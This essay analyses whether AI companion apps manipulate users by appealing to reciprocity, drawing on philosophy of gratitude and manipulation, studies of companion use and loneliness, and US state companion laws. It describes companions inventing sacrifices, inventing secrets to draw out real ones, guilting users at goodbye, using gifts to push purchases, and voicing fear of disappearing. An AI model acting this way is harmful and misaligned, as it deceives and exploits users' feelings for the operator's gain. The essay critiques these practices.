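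Most modern philosophers agree about intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude*, they hold that people owe gratitude only to an agent, roughly someone who can act on intentions, and only for what the agent did on purpose. The conditions they discuss most are these:

- The giver did the recipient some good, or at least tried to.
- The giver meant to benefit the recipient.
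- The giver took on some cost, sacrifice or risk.
- The recipient wanted the benefit, and nobody forced it on them.

The third condition, that the giver must sacrifice something, is the most doubtful. An all-powerful god could help people without any sacrifice, and it would be odd if nobody could be grateful to him. Defenders reply that even a god who helps one person passes up the chance to help another. Seneca thought it mean to insist that a favour must hurt the giver, and he was happy for the giver to gain too, as long as the giver was also thinking of the recipient.

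Mixed motives are therefore acceptable, but Weiss (1985), as described in the encyclopedia, argues that someone who gives in order to be able to demand a return has made a loan, not a gift. A giver can also spoil a real gift afterwards. Seneca's rule was that the giver should forget the favour at once and the recipient should always remember it, since "to remind a man of it is to ask him to return it". He tells of a man who escaped execution with the help of one of Caesar's friends and was reminded of it so often that he cried, "Give me back to Caesar!" Berger (1975) thinks that people may no longer owe gratitude to a benefactor who uses the favour to make them feel guilty.

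Benefactors may still ask for things, and someone who refuses a reasonable request from a person who once helped them looks ungrateful. But some philosophers deny that a benefactor ever has a right to a return, and Manela (2015), who is more sympathetic to benefactors, says they may protest at serious ingratitude but not demand repayment. So even when one person owes another gratitude, the benefactor has less power than a lender.

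### Does a companion's gift meet the conditions?

The benefit to the user can be real. Someone who gets through a bad night by talking to a companion is better off, whatever the companion is.

Goodwill is much harder to find. A language model writes kind sentences because its training made them likely, and nobody has shown that it wishes the user well. Seneca's lion had a better claim to goodwill, because it seemed to know the man it was protecting. The character also gives nothing up, and it can usually talk to one user without neglecting another.

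Companions come closest to meeting the condition of acceptance. The Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society* quotes the political philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a benefit that nobody asked for. Some of your neighbours find a public address system and list the 365 adults in the area, including you, who will each spend a day playing records, reading the news and telling funny stories. After 138 days, it is your turn. You have enjoyed the broadcasts, but Nozick argues that you have no obligation to give up your day. A companion that sends unrequested good-morning messages for 138 days has a weaker claim on its user than the neighbours have on you, because they each gave up a day.

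An operator could fairly reply that its users are not like the neighbour, since they downloaded the app and opened the messages. Simmons, in *The Principle of Fair Play*, makes acceptance the test of whether people who benefit from a shared scheme must do their part, and a user who asks for company at midnight has clearly accepted it. But acceptance is only one of the conditions, and accepting what an app offers, free or for a fee, doesn't mean agreeing to an open-ended debt.

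The operator also cannot rely on the arguments that philosophers use for states. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Klosko (2014) points out that people receive the most important benefits of a state whether they accept them or not, so refusing those benefits means something different from refusing goods that a provider can withhold. An operator can easily withhold a virtual necklace from someone who doesn't want it.

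### Could users owe the operator?

The company behind the companion does have intentions, and it spends money on computing. People can feel grateful to institutions, such as a school they attended, and they can owe money to a corporation. So the operator being a company doesn't settle whether users can owe it something in return.

Whether users owe an operator anything for a gift depends partly on the operator's motives. Seneca imagines a man who can win public office by ransoming ten captives. If there are many captives, the ten he ransoms owe him something for choosing them, but if there are only ten, they owe him nothing, because everything he did for them he was already doing for himself. An operator that gives coins to everyone who opens the app hasn't chosen anyone either, so by this reasoning its users owe it nothing for them.

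Seneca has another story that fits free users even better. A ferryman once took Plato across a river and asked for no fare. Plato thought this was a special compliment and said he was in the man's debt. Then he saw the ferryman carry one passenger after another for free, and took back what he had said. Seneca says a gift puts me in personal debt only if the giver gives it "because of me".

On paying users, Seneca agrees with Blau that an ordinary purchase leaves no debt of gratitude, even when the buyer can't live without the grain he buys. He makes an exception for a doctor who does far more than the fee requires, sitting by the bed with the patient's anxious friends and putting that patient ahead of everyone else who calls. The fee pays for the doctor's work, but the patient still owes something for the friendship.

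Many companions imitate this doctor. They remember the user's troubles, ask how the interview went and say they were worried. But personal attention is what a companion app sells, so the subscription already pays for it. The companion also doesn't put one user ahead of the others, because the same system may be telling thousands of people at once that they are its chief concern.

Some people who work for an operator may sincerely want to help lonely users, and a user might reasonably be grateful to them. Even then, a message such as "I stayed up with you" is a request to return a favour to the character rather than the staff who did the helping, and it leaves out any real sacrifice the staff made.

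### If the AI had interests of its own

A minority of philosophers think it can be appropriate to be grateful to something that isn't an agent. Bardsley (2013), writing about nature, argues that gratitude is appropriate when something has benefited us in a way we didn't deserve and the benefit didn't come from an accidental or regrettable feature of it. A companion's patience might qualify. Manela objects that these conditions justify appreciation and praise, but not gratitude. People can be glad it didn't rain on their wedding day without owing the weather anything. Even if Bardsley is right, it doesn't follow that a user who is grateful to a companion owes it twenty minutes of conversation.

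It would be a more serious matter if an AI had interests and goodwill of its own, because it could then meet the conditions in the ordinary way. A critic might say that its kindness wouldn't count, because its makers had trained it to be kind and it could not refuse. Simmons does hold that only voluntary help deserves gratitude. But Seneca says that good people can't help doing good either, because of what they want rather than because anyone forces them. An AI whose training had given it a real and settled wish to help might be more like the good person than like someone forced to help.

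This possibility is a reason to stay open-minded about future systems, but it does little to justify operators' appeals to reciprocity. Even if users owed an AI something, they would not owe it to the company that sells the presents. A request would also have to reflect what the AI wanted, and operators with a financial interest in the answer are badly placed to tell users what it wants.

### How philosophers define manipulation

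Reminding someone of a debt they don't owe isn't manipulative in itself. A friend who reminds you that you owe them lunch, and honestly but wrongly believes it, has only made a mistake. Philosophers generally place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is (Robert Noggle, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026).

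One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers things like hypnosis and subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine them, but excludes most everyday manipulation, such as guilt trips, because a person being guilt-tripped is still thinking. If the idea covers every appeal to emotion, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

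Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), whom Noggle quotes, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". This account fits many app and website designs, where the user can't see what the company is testing. Its weakness is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are usually obvious, and most people would still call them manipulative.

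On the trickery account, manipulation is an attempt to put something faulty into a person's mind. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defends a version that covers emotions and desires as well as beliefs. A lie gives someone a false belief, and a guilt trip gives them guilt that doesn't fit what they did. The account explains nagging less well, because nagging can wear people down without misleading them about anything.

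Other philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, though most of them say only that some manipulation is of this kind. Faden, Beauchamp and King (1986) describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with him.

Michael Klenk (2022) argues that a person manipulates someone when he tries to influence them without caring whether his method shows them reasons to do what he wants. A salesman who describes a car's brakes because they bear on whether to buy it is not manipulating the customer. He would be manipulating the customer if he chose between describing the brakes and bringing up the customer's dead father only by which was more likely to make the sale.

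### Where the accounts disagree

None of the six cases literally bypasses reason. The table applies the other four accounts, assuming the companion does only what is described in each case.

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: poem, nothing asked | No | No | No | No |
| B: invented secret, then a request for a real one | Partly | Yes, if the user believes it | Slight | Yes |
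| C: "stayed up with you" at goodbye | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: necklace, then a shop | Probably not | Unclear | Hardly any | Yes |
| E: social-skills practice | No | No | Slight, and agreed to | No |
| F: presents in a romance story | No | No | No | No |

The goodbye message (C) is manipulative on three of the four accounts. It implies a sacrifice that never happened, and it makes leaving feel ungrateful. But nothing about it is hidden, since anyone can see that it is meant to keep the user from leaving. If manipulation had to be hidden, this message would not count as manipulation, which seems a good reason to doubt that requirement.

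The accounts differ most on the necklace (D). The app tells no lie and puts little pressure on the user. The gift's purpose is fairly easy to work out, so it probably isn't hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense. Seeing the purpose may not protect the user, though, because people often repay gifts even when they recognise the motive. Whether the gift is trickery depends on whether the screen suggests that a return is due or merely shows items for sale. It is more clearly manipulation on Klenk's account, because a free necklace gives the user no reason to buy a coat for a character that can't wear one, and the designer who put the shop there presumably didn't mind that the user had no such reason.

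The invented secret (B) may deceive the user in two ways. They may believe that the companion has really confided something, and they may forget that the operator receives the secret they tell in return. The operator's access is the hidden part, because it is easy to overlook in a conversation that feels private.

The companion in the social-skills app (E) has no day for the user to ask about, but its remark still points to a good reason for changing, because people like it when others take an interest in them. By Klenk's standard this is the opposite of manipulation, even though reciprocity is mentioned more openly than in the necklace case.

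### The argument that it is manipulation

The strongest case against appeals to reciprocity combines the missing debt with the trickery and carelessness accounts:

1. An appeal to reciprocity, when it works as one, works by making users feel that they owe the companion something.
2. They don't owe the companion anything, or at least not what it is asking for.
3. The appeal therefore works through a mistake, either a false belief in a debt or a feeling of indebtedness that doesn't fit the facts.
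4. The operator profits from the mistake, and makes or keeps the appeal without caring whether users have a good reason to comply.
5. Influencing people through their mistakes, for profit and without caring about their reasons, is manipulation.
6. So the appeal is manipulative.

Step 1 is a claim about psychology, and the evidence for it is thin. In the experiments on farewells, guilt did not explain why people stayed, and someone who sends another message after "I stayed up with you" may just be polite or curious. If a companion's message works only through politeness or curiosity, this argument doesn't apply to it, although a different one might. But on Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation is an attempt, so a companion's reminder, like a lie nobody believes, could still count as manipulation even if it fails.

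Step 2 depends on the conditions for a debt, and it seems to hold for present-day companions. The phrase "or at least not what it is asking for" allows for the view that users owe a companion some courtesy. Courtesy might require saying goodbye, but hardly staying another hour or buying something.

Step 5 sets a stricter test for manipulation than either the trickery account or Klenk's account, so anyone who accepts either account should accept step 5. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden can reject it, but would then have to say that guilt trips aren't manipulative. The reference to profit isn't strictly necessary, because people can be manipulated for their own good, but it rules out the excuse that the operator was only trying to help.

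### Four objections

Nearly every adult who uses a companion app knows that the character isn't human, but this doesn't rule out a mistake, because people can have feelings that don't fit what they know. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI, a program" and then worried at length about what would become of her if he could no longer talk to her. The paper also cites reports of users who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion. These users were worried about the companion's needs, not repaying a favour, but knowing that it was a machine clearly hadn't stopped them from having these feelings.

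People can also make a mistake without holding a false belief. Noggle has more recently suggested that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. A user makes this kind of mistake if they know that the companion never sleeps and that they should go to bed, but stay because leaving feels mean. The objection does succeed for users who enjoy the reminder as a bit of theatre and leave when they like, but an operator can't assume that all its users are like that.

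*Friends and shops do the same.* The favours friends call in are usually real, so step 2 doesn't apply to them. When a friend invents a sacrifice to get their way, people readily call it manipulation. Noggle opens his 1996 paper by observing that much of the wrong people do to friends and loved ones is manipulation, so manipulation isn't harmless just because it is common.

Sarah Buss (2005) strengthens the objection. She argues that manipulation and deception are common in human life and often benign, and that courtship may even require them (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on manipulation). That is plausible, but in courtship both people are usually hoping for something and can get hurt. On a companion app, only the user can fall in love, and the company can run thousands of tests to find out what keeps users who do talking to the companion.

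The comparison with shops is the stronger half of the objection. A supermarket that gives out free cheese hopes people will buy some, and few would call that a serious wrong. An operator that says "here is a free item, and the rest are in the shop" is doing much the same. The necklace in case D differs because it comes from a character who is supposed to be fond of the user, whereas the supermarket doesn't present its samples as a sign of affection. So the objection holds for open promotions, but not for those that an operator disguises as affection.

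*The user chose the fiction.* This is the most successful of the four. Playwrights deliberately influence their audience's emotions and footballers deceive goalkeepers, but neither does anything wrong, because everyone involved has agreed to it. A user who sets up a romance (F) and has the characters exchange presents knows that any debt between the characters exists only in the story.

It is less clear how far the user's agreement extends. Someone might ask for a jealous, demanding lover and want the guilt trips too. That seems to be their business, as long as they know what they are choosing and can stop it. But a user who agrees to a story in which a character resents being left hasn't agreed to have real trouble leaving the app. One reasonable test is whether the character stops pleading when the user steps out of the story. If the user says they really do have to go to work and the character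 keeps pleading, the plea is no longer part of the fiction they chose.

Money complicates this. A user may happily spend coins on a present because it makes the scene better, as a collector buys costumes for a doll. The purchase becomes suspect when the character brings it up as something the user owes. Most users of a general companion app haven't set up such a story, so the objection hardly applies to the goodbye in case C.

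Suppose an operator trains a companion to keep conversations going, and the companion learns by itself to mention past kindnesses. No designer wrote the line, and the model may not have intentions, so it is unclear whether this counts as manipulation. Noggle's article lists several possible responses: manipulation never needs an intention, this isn't manipulation, or machines manipulate only in a looser sense. The problem doesn't arise on Klenk's account, because there manipulation requires a lack of care rather than an intention.

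Human manipulators don't always have a plan either. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. The presents make them feel guilty, which Manne thinks is their purpose, although Joan has never consciously admitted it. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for manipulation that you aim to get someone to do what you want and are reckless about how. An operator that rewards a model for longer conversations, without checking what the model says to get them, seems to fit Baron's description well. Knox and colleagues mention that the makers of the chatbot XiaoIce explicitly optimised it for engagement.

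Any friendly character will probably make some users feel indebted, whatever the company does, and an operator might offer this as a defence. Noggle's article has a good answer to a similar defence. A man on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't mean he may bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The effect is no longer an accident once an operator has seen in its records that reminders of past kindness keep people online and leaves the reminders in for that reason.

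The objection does matter for blame. A company that finds such messages in testing and trains the model not to send them has done nothing disgraceful, even if a few users had already seen them. But the messages were just as misleading for those users.

### How wrong is each case?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. Noggle describes a more moderate view, which Baron has defended, that there is a presumption against manipulation. On this view, the presumption doesn't apply in some settings, such as drama and games, and where it does apply, something more important can outweigh it.

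On this view, the poem (A) is fine. It would be suspect if the operator's records showed that the companion sends poems the day before a subscription runs out, and a user would have no way of knowing this. The social-skills app (E) is also fine, and arguably better than an app that never mentions the user's manners. It would be a problem if the companion sulked until the user asked about its day, or if the lesson always ended in a purchase. The romance (F) falls under the exception for fiction as long as the user can leave it easily.

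The appeal at goodbye (C) is the most clearly wrong. The debt is false, the companion raises it when it is most likely to hinder the user, and the operator gains from the extra time. No benefit outweighs this, because a user who wants to keep talking doesn't need a reminder.

The invented secret (B) is nearly as bad when the user believes it, and may be worse in its effects, because people can close an app tomorrow but can't take back what they have told it. If the companion says it is making up a story to start the conversation, most of the objection disappears. The necklace (D) is a milder wrong, and reasonable people may disagree about whether to call it manipulation, but the operator is still using a character's apparent affection to sell things just after the character has given the user a present.

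A harder case is a companion that calls in a favour for the user's own good. Suppose it says, "I stayed up with you last night, so promise me you'll ring your doctor." The sacrifice is still false, but the operator gains nothing and the user may gain a great deal. Noggle discusses a similar human example, in which a man manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution not to go back to an abusive partner. It is plausible both that he does the right thing overall and that an honest way of doing it would have been better. A companion can usually find an honest way, such as saying that the symptoms sound serious and that a doctor should look at them.

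## What speaks for letting companions expect something in return?

If a companion may never ask for anything, its users have a friend who only gives, which may be bad for them and may not be what they want. Defenders of more demanding companions can add that adults are free to choose such characters, and that a ban might forbid ordinary good manners. These arguments are serious, but they give little support to requests for users' money, data and time, which operators want most.

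### A companion that only gives

Taking without giving has consequences between people, as it did for the man in Blau's example who kept borrowing tools. But a user can ignore a companion's questions and talk about himself for a year, and the companion will probably be as friendly as on the first day.

In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues suggest that communicative habits from exchanges with AI could carry over into the way people talk to and judge each other, which they call "norm leakage". Nass and his colleagues thought people brought their manners to the computer, and norm leakage would be the reverse. Gu and colleagues expect flattering, compliant models to make it worse, because users learn that blunt demands get smooth replies.

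They describe several experiments by others but ran none themselves. In the clearest one, Tey and colleagues had 1,261 people interact with GPT-4, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI made more demanding requests, and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person from the AI group would be harsher than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

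Harrell and Traeger observed 4,171 people in economic games. Those who had encountered uncooperative bots later cooperated less with humans, and contact with bots in general reduced people's empathic concern. In other experiments, eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and a single conversation with a flattering model left users less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel.

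This is decent evidence for the worry but weak support for the proposed remedy. Tey's two groups talked to the same model, so the difference came from believing the partner was an AI, and a companion that expects thanks is still an AI. The bots in the economic games did harm by giving too little, not too much. Gu and colleagues also cite work by Kim and McGill, who found that when artificial agents show social and emotional abilities, people see humans as less human and become more tolerant of mistreatment of them. A companion with simulated needs could therefore make matters worse.

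The experiments measured short-term effects, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long these last or how large they are outside the laboratory. Some users may practise patience with an AI, or be curt only with machines. Messaging apps had already made people terse. The researchers recommend an AI that stays neutral when users give it blunt orders, answers demeaning ones calmly but firmly, and doesn't flatter. They don't suggest it should collect favours. A companion that asks a user not to insult it is asking for civility, which neither burdens the user nor profits the operator.

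Research on companion users points to a different problem, lost time with other people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at that point reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. The association is small. In the researchers' model, a user one standard deviation above average in intensity would be only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being through less time with people. The researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so lonely circumstances may have led to the heavy use.

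Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a two-year study in which Replika users' online language came to show more signs of distress. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks unconditional support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships". This view supports the case against companions that only give. But if users are losing time with other people, a companion that asks for more of their time in return for its kindness would leave them even less.

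AI may also weaken reciprocity between people by being useful, because someone who gets help from AI doesn't end up owing a colleague a favour. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and socialised more, and some of them described asking other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. But most of the participants used AI mainly for work, not company, and a chatbot that expected something in return would not have restored the favours between people.

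There seems to be no published trial of a companion that teaches turn-taking or sets limits. The closest is a dating simulator that therapists tested over three months with men who had long been single. According to *Therapists test an AI dating simulator* (Petrova, 2026), the men who completed the simulator reported less loneliness and distress, but these results don't cover how they treated other people. The social-skills app in case E is a sensible idea but still needs testing.

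### Do users want to give as well as receive?

Being looked after all the time can make someone feel like a patient. Friendships are valuable partly because the other person has opinions, objects to things and sometimes needs you. Users may miss this in a companion that only serves them.

Some users clearly value companions that push back. For *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43, and analysed more than 41,000 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Several people remembered being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship. Companions that disagreed with them seemed to have more of a mind of their own, and playful banter made the relationship feel more like one with a human.

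Other users like having no obligations. In Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, people said they were relieved not to have to worry about judgement or emotional burden when they talked to a chatbot. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) preferred AI relationships to human ones because AI is "always positive". One of the women Lee and colleagues interviewed said she loved her companion, knew that "he doesn't love me back", and had no problem with this.

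The best-known experiments on companions and loneliness suggest that good listening matters most. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a second experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

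To find out why, De Freitas and colleagues compared a companion they had built with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot limited to basic tasks. Competent conversation explained part of the benefit, but feeling heard explained more. Feeling heard means sensing that someone has understood you and responded with attention, empathy and respect. In the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), self-disclosure and distraction alone do not account for the effect. The experiment didn't vary whether the chatbots expected anything back, so it doesn't rule out some extra benefit from mutual exchange. But it gives no reason to think that a companion can comfort users only if they owe it something.

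Longer trials have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester university students either texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal each day. Only those who texted a student became less lonely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days.

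A defender of mutual companionship could argue that texting a person helped the students because the other student might also have had a bad day and needed a kind word back, whereas the chatbot needed nothing. But a real student differs from a chatbot in many other ways, including the chance of meeting for coffee. And if being needed is what helps, it is doubtful that a companion could provide the same benefit by inventing needs.

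Asking users to invest more in a companion may also leave them less time and energy for their relationships with people. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Love, Actually?*, which found that investing in a relationship with an AI companion had this effect for some groups.

The popularity of affectionate chatbots does not show that users want to be needed, because many users may be getting a more relationship-seeking chatbot without having asked for one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, most of them through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. It also tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that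 newer ones tended to seek relationships more.

Attachment also makes separation painful. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users felt the company had "lobotomized" their companions. Reactions to model changes and ways of coping with them made up a third of the Reddit discussions that Lee and colleagues analysed. People this attached to a companion would probably find it hardest to ignore a reminder of what it had done for them.

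### Demanding characters that users choose

Some adults may want a companion that sulks when forgotten and expects a present on its birthday. If they owe the companion something only within a story they have chosen, the expectation need not be manipulative, so banning it would require another reason.

Many users put a lot of work into their companions. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed wrote instructions for their companion's personality, and one based hers on a television character. Others preferred to discover the personality gradually or let the companion choose its own name. Interviewees also kept records of shared memories, set rules for their companions' behavior, and moved them to another company's model when an update changed them. A regulator who banned needy characters would be overruling choices that some of these users had made with care.

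But none of the 13 had been looking for romance. Their relationships grew out of tasks such as job applications, work advice and creative writing. Some companions started calling the user "wife" or "husband" without warning. Some said they were afraid of disappearing, and some asked the user to create a document to preserve their memories. Lee and colleagues report that such expressions of vulnerability often strengthened the bond. Accepting a companion's needs after becoming fond of it is a weaker choice than asking for a needy companion at the start.

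These people are also unusual. The researchers recruited them through companion communities and TikTok, about half reported past trauma, and they mostly used general-purpose chatbots instead of apps with coins and gift shops. Their experience shows that some adults can shape a companion to their taste, but it doesn't show that most users of companion apps have done so.

Users also need working controls to choose a fiction. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed told her companion that she disliked how he turned every subject to sex, and he answered that their relationship had already reached that stage. The argument that users choose the fiction doesn't cover a companion that treats their objections as part of the story.

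### Good manners and "design for reciprocity"

A badly written ban could harm users by making companions impersonal. Suppose a regulator told operators that companions must not "invoke reciprocity". A user says that her mother is ill, and the companion answers warmly and thanks her for telling it. The warmth and the thanks both return something, and in Banks's broad sense so does every other message in the conversation. A cautious company might remove all of this and leave users with impersonal, scripted replies.

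After the change to GPT-5, some participants in Lee and colleagues' study complained that new safety measures had altered how their companions talked, and one felt "made fun of" for oversharing. Others liked the new model better, including one who found their companion "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". These measures weren't about reciprocity, but they show that a restriction can hurt some of the people it is supposed to protect.

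This argument supports wording a rule carefully more than it supports allowing appeals to reciprocity. A companion that thanks a user or expresses sympathy isn't asking for anything in return, so a rule that covers only appeals to reciprocity would still allow both. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as a character's delighted thanks after a purchase, but most courtesy is clearly not an appeal to reciprocity.

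Chen and Hiniker themselves recommend that companies "design for reciprocity". They mean that a companion should match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to raise it, not that it should demand something in return. They rely on social penetration theory, which holds that people build relationships by noticing how intimate the other person is being and adjusting to it. If the user talks about football, the companion does too. If he confides that he is frightened of losing his job, it becomes more personal, and if he goes back to football the next day, so does the companion.

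A small difference in a companion's design could greatly affect how intimate a user becomes with it. Suppose a user starts at 2 on a scale of intimacy from 0 to 10. If the companion is always one point more intimate than the user, and the user moves halfway towards it in each exchange, the user reaches 7 after ten exchanges without ever deciding to. If the companion only matches the user, the level stays at 2 until the user changes it.

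*Bonding with AI* (2025), a thesis from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports that users were more likely to continue with companions that matched their intimacy but expressed greater passion and commitment than they did. Operators might therefore have a commercial reason to make companions match users' intimacy without matching them in everything. Chen and Hiniker base their proposal on theory and 16 interviews, and haven't tested it.

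### What the operator may ask for

These arguments support companions that disagree, object to insults, take turns in conversation and play demanding characters for people who want them. None of that requires a payment. A user can practise taking an interest in others by asking a character about its day, and buying the character a gift does not improve the practice. In a romance like case F, the characters can exchange presents that exist only in the text. If the user would rather buy a picture of the present, the app can sell one at a stated price without the character hinting that the user owes it one.

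An operator might reply that when a few enthusiasts buy presents in the shop, lonely people with little money can keep talking for free. De Freitas and colleagues point out that most companions offer basic conversation free, which makes them cheaper than alternatives such as gaming or keeping a pet. This is a fair argument for selling presents, though Nomi operates without a shop. It doesn't justify making users feel indebted so that they buy them.

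The case for letting companions expect personal information in return is even weaker. When a user confides something, a companion can respond at the same level of intimacy without asking them to confide more, and users can feel heard without telling the operator more than they meant to. A companion that invents a secret to draw out a real one (B) goes against "design for reciprocity", because it raises the level of intimacy first and then asks the user to match it.

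When a companion asks for more of a user's time, the user's interest is hard to separate from the operator's, because every good conversation takes time and operators generally earn more when users stay. A companion that asks to finish its story before the user changes the subject may be teaching ordinary manners. But those manners also require it to let the user go once they say goodbye.

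## What do current laws and company rules forbid?

Most laws on AI companions restrict simulated distress, pleas to stay and rewards for frequent use. None of these restrictions clearly covers a companion that reminds its user of a past favour. The closest rule is in Washington State, but it protects only minors. Adults in Europe and most of the United States depend mainly on general consumer law. Some AI developers have stricter rules, but these cover only the models they make.

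### Washington's eight techniques

In HB 2225, the Washington State Legislature requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a user. This duty applies if the operator knows that the user is under 18, or if the companion is directed at minors. The law lists eight techniques:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
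- praising the user excessively to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partner
- simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the companion
- encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults
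- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- soliciting gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

Suppose a companion tells a 15-year-old, "After all I gave you, you could buy me a coat." The item on spending comes closest to forbidding this. It would clearly cover "I can't stay with you unless you buy me a coat", but here the companion presents the coat as repayment for what it gave, not as a condition of staying together. A lawyer could argue that the reminder implies the same threat, because people who never return favours tend to lose their friends. That argument would be stronger if the companion became colder towards users who didn't buy anything.

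The wording could also cover the coat if "framed as necessary" describes only "other expenditures", because a companion's request for a gift would then count however it was framed. But the phrase more naturally applies to the whole list, since "other" suggests that gifts and purchases are also expenditures.

The item on guilt applies only when the user wants to leave or cut back, so it doesn't cover an appeal in the middle of a conversation. Read literally, it also covers only guilt that the companion pretends to feel, not guilt that it causes in the user. A companion that says "After all I gave you" expresses no guilt of its own, though a court might see the remark as simulated distress.

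In test case C, the companion recalls at goodbye that it "stayed up" with the user, which probably counts as discouraging a break. The necklace followed by a shop (D) probably falls outside the law, because the app never suggests that the relationship depends on a purchase. The invented secret (B) matches none of the eight items. The law restricts advice to keep secrets from parents, but not attempts to draw secrets out.

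The word "including" introduces the list, so a court could apply the law to techniques the legislature didn't name. It would first have to decide that calling in a favour is manipulative, and the law doesn't define manipulation. A judge who thought manipulation had to be hidden might well allow the coat example, while one who accepted the trickery account might not.

A breach counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) calls this a "backdoor" right for individuals to sue, without the fixed damages available in California and Oregon. Private claimants under the Act must show an injury to their business or property. A teenager who bought the coat has lost money, but one who lost an hour's sleep would find it harder to sue. Oregon's companion law also allows claims for "other injury", with damages of at least $1,000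 per violation.

### What adults in Washington get

None of the eight items protects adults. An adult user gets an AI notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human or producing anything that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice.

This last requirement might cover some appeals to reciprocity. "I went without sleep for you" is hard to reconcile with a notice that the speaker isn't human, because software doesn't sleep. A court could reasonably decide that the sentence conflicts with the notice, or that users take it as a figure of speech. "I was there for you last night" would be safer for the operator because it doesn't imply a human body, but it could make a user feel just as indebted.

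The notice may not make users much less likely to return a favour, since Fogg and Nass's participants returned favours to what was obviously a computer.

### Other American states

Twelve states had passed companion laws by 1 September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force and that the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require AI notices, and all except New York's and Rhode Island's impose extra duties towards minors. The table compares four of the laws on two points that matter for reciprocity, and the rules it lists apply only to minors.

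| Law | Guilt and distress | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, HB 2225 | Simulated feelings, when the user wants to leave or cut back | No separate rule |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Simulated feelings or attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, when the user wants to leave or cut back | Variable rewards or affirmations |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 with the August draft rules | Guilt or distress used to encourage continued engagement, at any time | Points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals |
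| California, SB 243 | No rule | No rule |

Oregon's wording on guilt is clearer than Washington's because it refers to guilt "in the user". It would almost certainly cover the goodbye in case C. But Oregon has no equivalent of Washington's item on gifts and spending, and its definition of a companion is narrower. Gluck explains that the system must remember earlier sessions, sustain a personal dialogue and ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. An operator might therefore avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions, even if its character kept reminding users of old favours.

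The rules on rewards in Oregon and Colorado address unpredictable rewards, which keep people checking for the next one, as a slot machine does. Gifts work differently, because they can make someone feel indebted even if they arrive on schedule. The daily coins in Replika, Linky and Paradot are entirely predictable, so these rules may not cover them.

On 11 August 2026, Colorado's attorney general filed draft rules for applying the state's law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) count login streaks as rewards, along with extra features that users unlock by staying longer or returning more often. Relationship levels in some companion apps fit that description. But the statute covers only rewards given at unpredictable intervals, and the rules can't remove that condition.

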